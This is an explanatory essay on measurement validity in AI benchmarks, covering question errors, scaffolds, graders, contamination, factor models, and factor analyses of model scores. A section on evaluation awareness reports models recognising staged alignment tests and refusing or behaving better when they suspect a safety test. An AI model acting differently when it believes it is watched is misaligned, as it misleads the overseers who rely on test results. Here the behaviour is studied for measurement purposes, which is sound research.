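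Response patterns can help find suspect questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and collected 20 answers from each model to each question. They flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. Across three sets of models, they flagged 48–58% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 27–32% in MMLU, and 4–8% in MATH, a set of competition problems. The rule is meant to flag no more than about 5% of questions that behave normally, so the figure for MATH is close to what chance alone could produce.

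A flagged question isn't necessarily faulty, because a weaker model can beat a stronger one when the weaker model's training happened to cover the topic. The share of GSM8K questions flagged also ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the set of models, so it shouldn't be treated as an error rate. Someone still has to read the flagged questions to find the actual errors.

Benchmarks that reuse the same questions, as many in Bean and colleagues' review do, also share any errors in the answer keys. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can also have flaws that raise scores instead of lowering them. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Such flaws raise the scores of the weakest systems most.

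### Formats, scaffolds and simulated users

Errors caused by a prompt template or answer format are often shared, because all the questions in a benchmark usually have the same template and format, and several benchmarks may use the same ones. These errors favour systems whose training resembled the format. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists 120 variants of 84 benchmarks, because some benchmarks have more than one prompt or scoring rule. BigCodeBench, a programming test, has one version that asks for the completion of a piece of code and another that gives instructions in words, and the same model gets different scores on the two versions even though the tasks are the same.

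Agents' scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that handles tools, search and recovery from mistakes. The chapter counts 134 combinations of model and scaffold in the results for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Reading these as results for the models alone credits the models with the scaffolds' contribution. A good scaffold raises a developer's scores on every benchmark it is used for, which looks the same as higher model ability.

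Some agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. In a study that Caban describes, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people from four countries, simulated customers made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A test with both kinds of task would therefore have two opposite biases, which might cancel out in the average score even if both were large.

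### Graders

When a language model marks the answers, its biases affect scores on every benchmark that uses it, raising them for systems whose style it favours and lowering them for others. A well-known worry is that models favour their own work. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts more highly when told that Claude had written them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card. The older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

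That is reassuring about authorship labels, but it doesn't show whether a grader that isn't told who the author is gives higher scores to its own style or accepts mistakes it would have made itself.

Evaluators usually check a grader by seeing whether a second one agrees. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban deliberately chose papers from known problem areas, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Even high agreement would not show that graders are accurate, because two graders that both overrate long answers will agree with each other. Caban makes the same point about graders who all see the same distorted input. The survey has this limitation too. Three language models checked Caban's coding, and agreement among all four raters was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this does not rule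 out that they all misread the papers in the same way.

Caban also proposes a rule for combining errors from different stages of an evaluation. If the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, the score preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. The multiplication assumes the three losses are independent. If one company's models write the tasks, simulate the users and grade the results, the same bias may enter at all three stages, and Caban says the rule is then too optimistic. The rule is only a heuristic, and Caban couldn't quantify the loss from grading for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper.

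### Contamination

Contamination raises scores. Suppose 10% of the questions in a benchmark have leaked and a system remembers their answers. If it would otherwise have scored 60%, it now scores 64%. A system that would have scored 90% gets only 91%, so the same leak makes the two systems look closer in ability than they are.

Leaks probably differ between developers, who collect different data and filter it with different care. If only one benchmark leaked, the error is specific to that benchmark. But a large web crawl will pick up many public benchmarks together, so a developer that filters badly gets higher scores on all of them, as in the second numerical case. The problem is worse if larger models also remember more of their training data, because contamination then rises with ability.

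The usual defence is to write new questions. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from ongoing programming competitions, so they are newer than the models' training data. This assumes that new problems aren't close copies of old ones. Adding problems also makes scores harder to compare over time. Older models have attempted 713 or 880 of the problems and newer ones all 1,055, so a difference between their scores could come from the problems rather than the models.

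### Awareness of being tested

Alignment tests check whether a system behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a staged opportunity to deceive someone, sabotage a project or help with a crime. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a situation is a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model could therefore have behaved differently in almost every run, though considering the possibility doesn't mean that it concluded it was being evaluated or acted on the possibility.

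A system's awareness that it is being tested can shift its scores on all alignment tests together, because the tests are all staged. A system that recognises staged scenarios can behave well in both a test of deception and a test of sabotage. If two systems are equally likely to misbehave in real use, the one that is better at spotting tests will look safer on every benchmark. Across many systems, the benchmark scores will therefore correlate, and an analyst may name the common factor "alignment" when part of it is skill at spotting tests. If all systems come to recognise all tests, awareness no longer varies between them, so it shifts every score but leaves no trace in the correlations.

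*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) measured how often the open-weight model Qwen3-32B refused 55 harmful requests, each run 500 times. The requests were chosen because they produced the most evaluation awareness. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when the reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it treated the request as a test of its safety. The refusal rate over all runs was 44.7%. If the awareness caused the difference and were absent in real use, the test would overstate refusals by 10 percentage points.

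That condition may not hold, because these rates are only correlations. A blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and invite a refusal. Giving every request equal weight narrows the gap somewhat, to 38.8% against 73.6%, but doesn't rule out this explanation.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. In one experiment, described in an Anthropic system card quoted in a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguished tests from conversations. Misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's audits increased moderately, and much more than when the researchers suppressed random signals as a control, so awareness had made that model's scores look better. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect of awareness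 on safety-related behaviour varied between models in both size and direction.

Developers say more about how common evaluation awareness is than about its effect. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. (This criterion is stricter than the one behind AISI's 96%, so the two figures don't conflict.) In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of which way behaviour changed, or how far. The complaint seems fair, but such an estimate would be hard to get just by comparing runs with and without the thought when 96 out of 100 contain it, since only four are left for comparison. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*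 (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that models could barely distinguish from real use when the tasks were ordinary. Relying on it means assuming the same holds for tasks that tempt a model to misbehave, which are the ones that look staged. Another remedy is to suppress the internal signal for a model's awareness of being tested, which assumes that the signal represents only that awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work that found an overlap between this signal and signals about the user's intentions, so suppressing one may disturb the other.

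### Varied methods

If a nuisance comes from the testing method, evaluators can measure the construct using several methods. For example, in the four benchmarks that load 0.6 on reasoning and 0.5 on a nuisance, the nuisance could be skill with an answer format, where each format requires a skill unrelated to the others.

| Formats | Correlations | Omega from a one-factor fit | Reasoning's share of the total score |
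| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for all four benchmarks | All 0.61 | 0.86 | 51% |
| Two, each for two benchmarks | 0.61 within a format, 0.36 between | One factor does not fit | 62% |
| Four, one for each benchmark | All 0.36 | 0.69 | 69% |

With four formats, the error that was shared becomes specific to each test and averages out in the total. Omega falls from 0.86 to 0.69 even though the total is a much better measure of reasoning. Someone who picked benchmarks for a leaderboard to maximise omega would pick the worst of the three designs.

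A single benchmark with a different format is not enough to reveal the problem. If three benchmarks share a format and a fourth uses another, the three correlate at 0.61 with each other and at 0.36 with the fourth. One factor still fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.78 for the three and 0.46 for the fourth. The evaluator might well drop the fourth benchmark as the weakest, though it measures reasoning just as well as the others and is the only one without the format effect they share.

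When we vary the method, we assume that the methods share no other source of error and that they all measure the same construct. The second assumption can easily fail, because a written proof may require abilities that a multiple-choice question doesn't. The multitrait-multimethod design, which measures several constructs with each of several methods, makes this easier to check.

### The bifactor model

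The bifactor model estimates the nuisances instead of averaging them out. For benchmark i in group k, it is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + γᵢηₖ + εᵢ

Here θ is the general factor, which affects all the benchmarks, and ηₖ is a factor specific to group k, such as the benchmarks with one answer format. In the standard version, the group factors are uncorrelated with θ and with each other. Two benchmarks in the same group therefore have a correlation of λᵢλⱼ + γᵢγⱼ, and two in different groups have a correlation of λᵢλⱼ. The difference between these correlations makes it possible to estimate the nuisance effect of the group factors.

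Suppose there are six benchmarks, two in each of three formats, with the same loadings as before (0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on the format factor). The variance of the total score is 18.30, of which 12.96 comes from the general factor, 3.00 from the formats and 2.34 from the remaining error. Omega is 0.87 if the calculation includes both kinds of factor and 0.71 if it includes only the general factor. The second figure is called omega hierarchical, and an evaluator who wants to interpret the total as a measure of one thing should report it.

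This model requires at least three groups of benchmarks. With two groups of two, the correlations between groups are all 0.36, which could come from loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 or of 0.75 and 0.48. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the two formats measure the capability equally well or one is much better.

The model also depends on grouping the benchmarks correctly. If the strongest systems are also the best at every format, the assumption that the factors are unrelated fails, and part of the format skill ends up in θ. Any nuisance that affects all the benchmarks, such as widespread contamination, also ends up in θ. If the groups are subjects rather than formats, the mathematics factor might be a real part of reasoning rather than an error, and we can't tell which from the equation.

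### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits the variance of scores by source. A facet is any condition of a test that varies, such as the format, the grader or the set of questions. In its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends treating the scoring rule as a facet too, because changing the rule can change a model's measured ability.

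For comparisons between systems that all take the same tests, what matters is how much each condition changes the differences between systems. With formats and benchmarks as the facets, and each benchmark given in one format, the share of the average score's variance that comes from stable differences between systems is

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × format)/F + σ²(rest)/B]

where F is the number of formats, B is the number of benchmarks, spread evenly over the formats, and each σ² is a variance. The system × format term is large if some systems do well in one format and others in another.

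With the values from the earlier example (0.36 for systems, 0.25 for system × format and 0.39 for the rest), the formula gives 0.51 for four benchmarks in one format, 0.59 for 100 benchmarks in one format and 0.62 for four benchmarks in two formats. Using a second format therefore raises the result more than adding 96 benchmarks in the first one, and it probably costs much less.

To estimate the variances, an evaluator has to deliberately vary the conditions, for example by giving every system the same questions in several formats and having several graders mark each answer. Language models don't remember earlier sessions, so evaluators have little reason not to do this.

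The method assumes that the chosen formats are a fair sample of the ones the evaluator cares about, and it can only separate sources that vary in the study. With a single format, the 0.25 would be added to the 0.36, and the evaluator would report 0.61 as differences between systems. Evaluation awareness is harder to separate than format because every run in the study is a test. The formula includes its effect in the variance between systems unless the evaluator can add observations from real use, or from a set-up that models cannot distinguish from real use.

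## Whether the construct causes the scores

In the equation x = λθ + ε, a system's score depends on its position on the latent variable. If that dependence is causal, the model is reflective: reasoning ability makes a system more likely to answer correctly, and the answers reflect the ability. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + ζ

C is the construct, each w is a weight, and ζ (zeta) is a residual for any part of the construct that the indicators don't cover. Many formative indices omit the residual.

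*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) uses socioeconomic status, the standard example of a formative construct. Researchers compute it from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise raises a person's status rather than resulting from it. Dominance, a personality trait, works the other way round, because it makes people more inclined to agree that they would make good military leaders.

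### Dropping an indicator

We can tell the two models apart by asking whether dropping an indicator changes the construct and whether the indicators have to correlate.

The four invented benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the model is reflective, dropping the first benchmark lowers omega from 0.84 to 0.74, so the total measures θ less precisely. But θ is still the same variable, and the other benchmarks keep their loadings. Dropping income from socioeconomic status, by contrast, changes the concept being measured.

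Reflective indicators have to correlate, because r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ is zero only if one of the loadings is zero, but formative indicators may or may not. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, give the example of measuring healthy eating with questions about fruit, sugar and junk food. The answers would probably correlate, and one factor might fit them well. But if somebody eats many vegetables because they have a large garden, the factor model treats the garden's effect as error, even though it makes that person's diet healthier. A lack of correlation is therefore evidence against a reflective model, but indicators that correlate may still be formative.

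### Leaderboards, components and the ten-domain score

Suppose a leaderboard averages scores in mathematics, coding and translation. System A scores 90, 60 and 60, and system B scores 70, 70 and 85, so B leads by 75 to 70. Without translation, A leads by 75 to 70. If the average is only an index, the two versions rank the systems on different things and neither is wrong. If the average is meant to estimate general capability, at most one ranking is right, and the leaderboard's compiler needs evidence that such a capability causes all three scores.

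Principal component analysis is formative, because a component is a weighted sum of the scores. If the evaluator in the four-benchmark example drops the fourth benchmark, the first component becomes a different sum, and its loadings on the other three change from 0.89, 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83. The factor loadings stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) adds that the components model places no testable restrictions on the data, so it fits any set of scores. Researchers then choose between indices on practical grounds, which might include how well each predicts success at school or work.

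*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious index. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

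The AGI score is formative because dropping a domain changes what "AGI" means and the domains don't have to correlate. GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics and none in memory storage. Without memory storage, it would have 57 points out of 90, or 63%. A system that could not store new memories could then reach 100% and count as AGI. The score would make just as much sense if mathematics and auditory processing were unrelated across AI systems.

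This is easy to miss because the domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis. Psychologists usually interpret the theory's factors reflectively, and Hendrycks and colleagues also use reflective language when they describe testing whether AI systems possess the "underlying" abilities that humans have. But they chose the equal 10% weights "to prioritize breadth" and didn't estimate them from data, so the research on humans may support the list of domains but doesn't support the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI.

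Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points from the two domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score lets strengths make up for gaps because it is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean of the same ten domains would give GPT-5 a score of 0%. No experiment could show which mean is correct, because the disagreement is about whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent.

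### A common factor without a common cause

A good one-factor fit does not prove that a construct causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues mention a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the tosses, scored as answers to test items, fitted a standard IRT model perfectly.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson developed a more troubling counterexample from 1916 onwards. In it, each test-taker has N small abilities, which Thomson called bonds. These are unrelated to one another across test-takers, and each has a variance of 1. A test draws on each ability with probability p, independently of what other tests draw on, and the score is the sum of the abilities drawn.

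Test 1 draws about p₁N abilities, so its variance is about p₁N. Tests 1 and 2 have about p₁p₂N abilities in common. The abilities they don't share are unrelated, so the covariance is also about p₁p₂N. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

This is the common-factor result, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, where each loading is the square root of p. If four tests draw shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, their loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. On average, the six correlations equal those in the four-benchmark example, and all three tetrad products are 0.3024.

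With 1,000 abilities, for instance, test 1 draws about 810 and test 2 about 640, and they share about 518. The correlation is 518/√(810 × 640), or 0.72. Because the draws are random, the actual correlation would typically differ from 0.72 by about 0.01.

The sum of all 1,000 abilities behaves like θ here. It correlates with test 1 at 810/√(810 × 1,000), or 0.9, and once it is held constant the tests are on average uncorrelated. The abilities that all four tests use are not θ, because there are only about 91 of them and holding their sum constant would lower the correlation between tests 1 and 2 only from 0.72 to 0.68. The sum of all 1,000 abilities is an index, though, so two test-takers with the same total could be good at quite different things.

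Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) show in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that statistics cannot distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's model, which has a single general factor. Their result concerns human test scores, but the algebra is the same for AI benchmarks. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, stresses that the two models still give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

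*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, suggests looking at expected scores rather than correlations. If one factor determines the expected scores on four tests, every test-taker's expected scores lie on a single line in four-dimensional space. Thomson's model has no such restriction when there are more abilities than tests. Evaluators can run AI systems many times to estimate their expected scores, but the test would only work if each benchmark's specific component were small, because these components push scores off the line even under Spearman's model.

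Eysenck and Jensen, two psychologists who defended the general factor, objected to Thomson's model because some very narrow tests have high loadings, which is odd if a high loading means that a test uses a large share of the mind. They also noted that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments. Tredoux (2025) makes the more basic objection that every bond can add points on any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has replaced one general factor (which psychologists call g) with "a gaggle of little gs". This seems right about what the model assumes, but one ability is still different from a thousand unrelated ones, and we cannot tell from the correlations which is present.

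### Mutualism

The abilities in Thomson's model have no effect on one another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) presents a mutualism model, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. If biologists measured the water quality, plants and animals of several lakes, they might find that all the measures correlate and that one factor dominates. Interactions between the parts of each ecosystem could explain this without a hidden quantity that raises every measure.

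The model borrows its equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated to each other, and every M was 0.05. Solving the equation for these values gives

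xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The average ability therefore reaches 12 instead of 3. Any two abilities correlate at 0.51, because both contain the same sum. One factor fitted the simulated scores well, although the simulation contained no common cause. The results looked almost the same in a second simulation, where abilities didn't help each other but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if a single biological resource influenced them all.

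The sum of the limits is again only a total. One person's may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

Correlations can sometimes reveal mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the version with equal M is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, but a version whose helping relations form a circle isn't equivalent to any factor model. Bartholomew and colleagues considered it unclear whether mutualism has any advantage over Spearman's or Thomson's model.

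Experiments can provide more evidence about what causes the scores. In the first simulation, raising the limit of one ability by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. Van Bork and colleagues explain that under a common-cause model, changing one indicator doesn't change the others. Psychologists can rarely run such experiments, but an AI developer can train a copy of a model on coding and then test its mathematics. If the mathematics score doesn't change, that is evidence against coding ability supporting mathematical ability. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the training might have strengthened a common cause or some of the small abilities in Thomson's pool that both tests use.

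### Does the latent variable have to be real?

An evaluator might prefer to use factor models without taking a position on what θ is. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent, and that latent variable models only make sense if the latent variable exists independently of the test. The core of their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who use these models treat a weighted sum of scores as an estimate of each test-taker's position on θ.
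2. Such an estimate can be wrong. John may score higher than Jane although his true position is lower, and the model even gives the probability of this mistake.
3. An estimate can only be wrong if there is a true position for it to miss.
4. The true position can't be the weighted sum, because a number cannot be a wrong estimate of itself.
5. Therefore each test-taker has a position on θ that doesn't depend on the test.

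An operationalist, who thinks a construct is just the procedure for measuring it, would say that a system has no position on the construct beyond its sum score. Borsboom and colleagues reply that every set of items would then define its own latent variable. Items a and b would measure one thing and items b and c another, so nobody could claim that all three measure the same thing. Adaptive testing would also make no sense, because it places systems that answered different questions on one scale.

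Borsboom and colleagues have a different reply to constructivists, who regard latent variables as inventions of the human mind. If a constructivist takes "the model is true" to mean only that it fits the observable data perfectly, then any two models that fit perfectly are both true. A model with one latent variable can fit exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues concede that a constructivist might find a way around this.

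They also argue from the choice of model. Psychologists use reflective models, in which differences in θ come before differences in scores, and this is hard to square with the idea that θ is made out of the scores. (Borsboom later built a definition of validity on the same causal relation.)

Jonas and Markon defend the opposite view, which they call descriptivism, in a 2016 paper that Van Bork and colleagues quote at length. They see a common factor as a convenient summary of observed relationships. They argue that a reflective model can describe data from any number of causal processes, so its form cannot show which process produced the data. Thomson's model and mutualism describe two such processes.

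An empiricist can also explain error without a hidden quantity. Suppose an evaluator uses four benchmarks to rank system A above system B, and B then does better on the next forty. The observable scores are enough to show that the evaluator was wrong. On this view, two tests "measure the same thing" if they support the same predictions about further tests, which also accounts for items a, b and c. This is probably the strongest reply to the five-step argument, because it accepts that estimates can be wrong and disputes only what they are wrong about.

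Thomson's model also casts doubt on how much the argument establishes. The sum of the 1,000 abilities has a definite value for each test-taker, and four tests can estimate it wrongly. All five steps hold for the sum, yet it is an index and not a common cause of the scores. A realist needs a separate argument to get from "there is a fact about θ" to "θ causes the scores".

Van Bork and colleagues give three reasons to interpret a factor as a cause of its indicators when the aim is to measure a construct. First, shared variance can't explain why the indicators correlate, because it is another description of the correlation. Second, if a factor were only a summary, there would be no reason to discard each indicator's unique variance, as the healthy-eating example shows. Third, there would be no reason to impose local independence, since principal components would summarise the data without it.

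The empiricist has an answer to the last two points. Variance unique to one benchmark doesn't help predict scores on the next, so separating it from shared variance is useful even if prediction is the only goal. The point about explanation is harder to answer. A common cause, Thomson's pool and mutualism can all predict the same scores, but they imply different results if a developer trains a system on one skill. An evaluator who only wants to rank systems or forecast their results can therefore do without realism, but one who says that a system solved a problem because it reasons well needs it.

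### Differences between systems and processes inside them

The second main claim of Borsboom and colleagues is that even if θ is real and causes differences in scores, it may not operate within any one test-taker. The usual factor model comes from comparing many people at one point in time, so it describes how people differ and contains no information about how one person produces an answer.

Their example is Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Perception, memory and insight all play a part in this process, but general intelligence is not an additional step in it. General intelligence is a concept for explaining why Einstein does better than another test taker, John.

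A cause also has to vary with its effect. In the standard model, Einstein's position on θ is constant, so it cannot explain variation in his own answers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that saying he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is a disguised comparison between Einstein and other people. They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person in his place could, but nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way.

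Differences between people can also have a different structure from the variation within each person over time. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which one person's scores over time followed a one-factor model, another's followed a two-factor model, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even though most individuals' scores had some other structure.

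Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of construct. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same structure describes both how a person changes over time and how people differ, which may be true of moods. It is locally heterogeneous if individuals have different structures. It is locally irrelevant if it is so stable within each person that it explains only differences between people.

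Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a purely between-person cause is impossible. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, summarises the objection and replies to it. The objection relies on Judea Pearl's theory that X causes Y if setting X to a new value from outside would change Y. If something is a cause in a population, it must be a cause in some part of the population, and Weinberger takes that part to be an individual. So anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must also accept that changing John's intelligence would change John's scores. On this view, only locally homogeneous constructs could be causes.

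Borsboom replies that a position on θ is relative. If John is at 1, this means only that he is one standard deviation above the population's average, ahead of 84% of the population. He would move to 0 if he became less able, or if his ability stayed the same and the average rose by one standard deviation. Either change would lower his standardized test score as the model predicts. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the 2014 Tour de France if he had ridden more slowly or if somebody else had ridden faster.

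The reply shows that a purely between-person cause is logically possible, though only in a weak sense of "cause". If John answered 40 questions correctly before the population improved, he still answers 40 afterwards. Borsboom doesn't find the interpretation plausible or desirable, and thinks it cannot support research such as the search for genes for intelligence. Weinberger's view seems closer to what most people mean when they say an ability causes a performance.

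Evaluators move an AI model in the second way, as with John, whenever they recalibrate the scale on a stronger generation of models. A factor found across AI models likewise describes how those models differ. It might come from developers' budgets, for example, if more computing power in training raises scores on every benchmark. The budget would then be a common cause of the differences, but it isn't a process that runs inside a model when it answers a question. Conversely, if all the models reasoned equally well, there would be no reasoning factor, even if they all reasoned very well.

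θ is fixed for a model whose parameters don't change, so it also cannot explain why that model answered one question correctly and failed another of the same difficulty. In Borsboom and colleagues' terms, θ is locally irrelevant across repeated runs of a fixed model, because only random error varies between the runs.

Researchers have to study an individual model to find out what happens inside it. They could save copies of the model at many points during training, test each copy on the same benchmarks, and check whether the scores rise and fall together in the pattern found across models. This would be much easier than following a person from childhood. However, most scores go up during training, so they will correlate over time whether or not they share a cause. The researchers would have to remove that common trend first, or vary something other than the amount of training, such as the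 subjects in the training data.

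## What factor analyses of AI benchmark scores have found

A factor analysis of AI benchmark scores treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Nearly every analysis of capability benchmarks has found that the scores correlate positively and that one factor accounts for much of the correlation, as Spearman found for schoolchildren. Researchers disagree about how much of this general factor is explained by model size. It is also unclear how far the findings generalise beyond the models that happen to be on a leaderboard.

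### The early studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises three earlier studies and presents a new one. In one of these earlier studies, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models, released between June 2021 and January 2023, on tasks from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite. They extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they attributed to the small sample. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

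David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) took 3,862 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They tried to group the benchmarks by the abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but no factor model of that kind fitted acceptably. The factor model that did fit had a general factor, on which every benchmark loaded, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. The size of the language models explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

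Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis on 77 models and seven benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three for 96.7%. Their aim was to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks from the component scores of weaker models, and this worked better than predicting from model size or computing power.

The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor had 33% of the common variance, meaning the part that the benchmarks share. Ilić and Gignac's 65.6% is a share of all the variance, including error. Ruan and colleagues' 80% is too, but it belongs to a component, and components absorb some error. (If seven benchmarks all correlated equally, a first component with 80% would correspond to a common factor with about 77%.)

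### Model size and the dominant factor

Kearns suspected that the general factor was a stand-in for model size. To test this, he collected scores for 4,395 models from the final version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, after excluding 181 with missing data. The scores covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators picked tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, and keeping track of objects while people swap them.

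The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, it was 0.48. We can work out roughly what this implies. If size explains a share s of the variance of every task, the correlation that remains is

(0.64 − s) / (1 − s)

which is 0.48 when s is 0.31. Size then accounts for 0.31 of the original 0.64, or about half of what the tasks have in common. The other half is still there among models of the same size.

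Kearns next compared four versions of an exploratory analysis with five factors. Two of them include model size as a predictor of each capability:

capability = w × log(n) + residual

where n is the number of parameters and w is the effect of size on that capability. Two of the four also transform the scores, because performance usually follows an S-shaped curve as models grow:

x′ = log[(x − c) / (1 − x)]

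Here x is the score as a proportion and c is the score from guessing, which is 0.5 on a task with two options. On such a task, a rise from 75% to 85% moves x′ from 0 to 0.85, while a rise from 85% to 95% moves it from 0.85 to 2.20, so ten points count for more near the top. Kearns calls the version with both changes the structured capabilities model.

| Size as a predictor | Transformed scores | RMSEA | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
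| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Yes | No | 0.089 | Not reported |
| No | Yes | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the plain factor model, which leaves out model size, one factor accounts for 72% of the common variance, and size explains 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured capabilities model, which includes size, no factor dominates. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and that including size shows it to be a proxy for scale.

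The third row of the table shows that the dominant factor splits in almost exactly the same way when Kearns transforms the scores and leaves size out, so the size term can't have caused the split.

The split would be weak evidence in any case. When an exploratory analysis has several factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the software picks one by a procedure called rotation. Suppose half the tests load 0.8 on one factor and 0.3 on another, while the other half load 0.8 and −0.3. The first factor then has 88% of the common variance. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, the loadings become 0.78 and 0.35 for one half of the tests and 0.35 and 0.78 for the other, and each factor has 50%. Both sets of loadings give the same correlations between tests (0.73 within each half and 0.55 between the halves), so whether one factor dominates here depends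 only on the choice of rotation.

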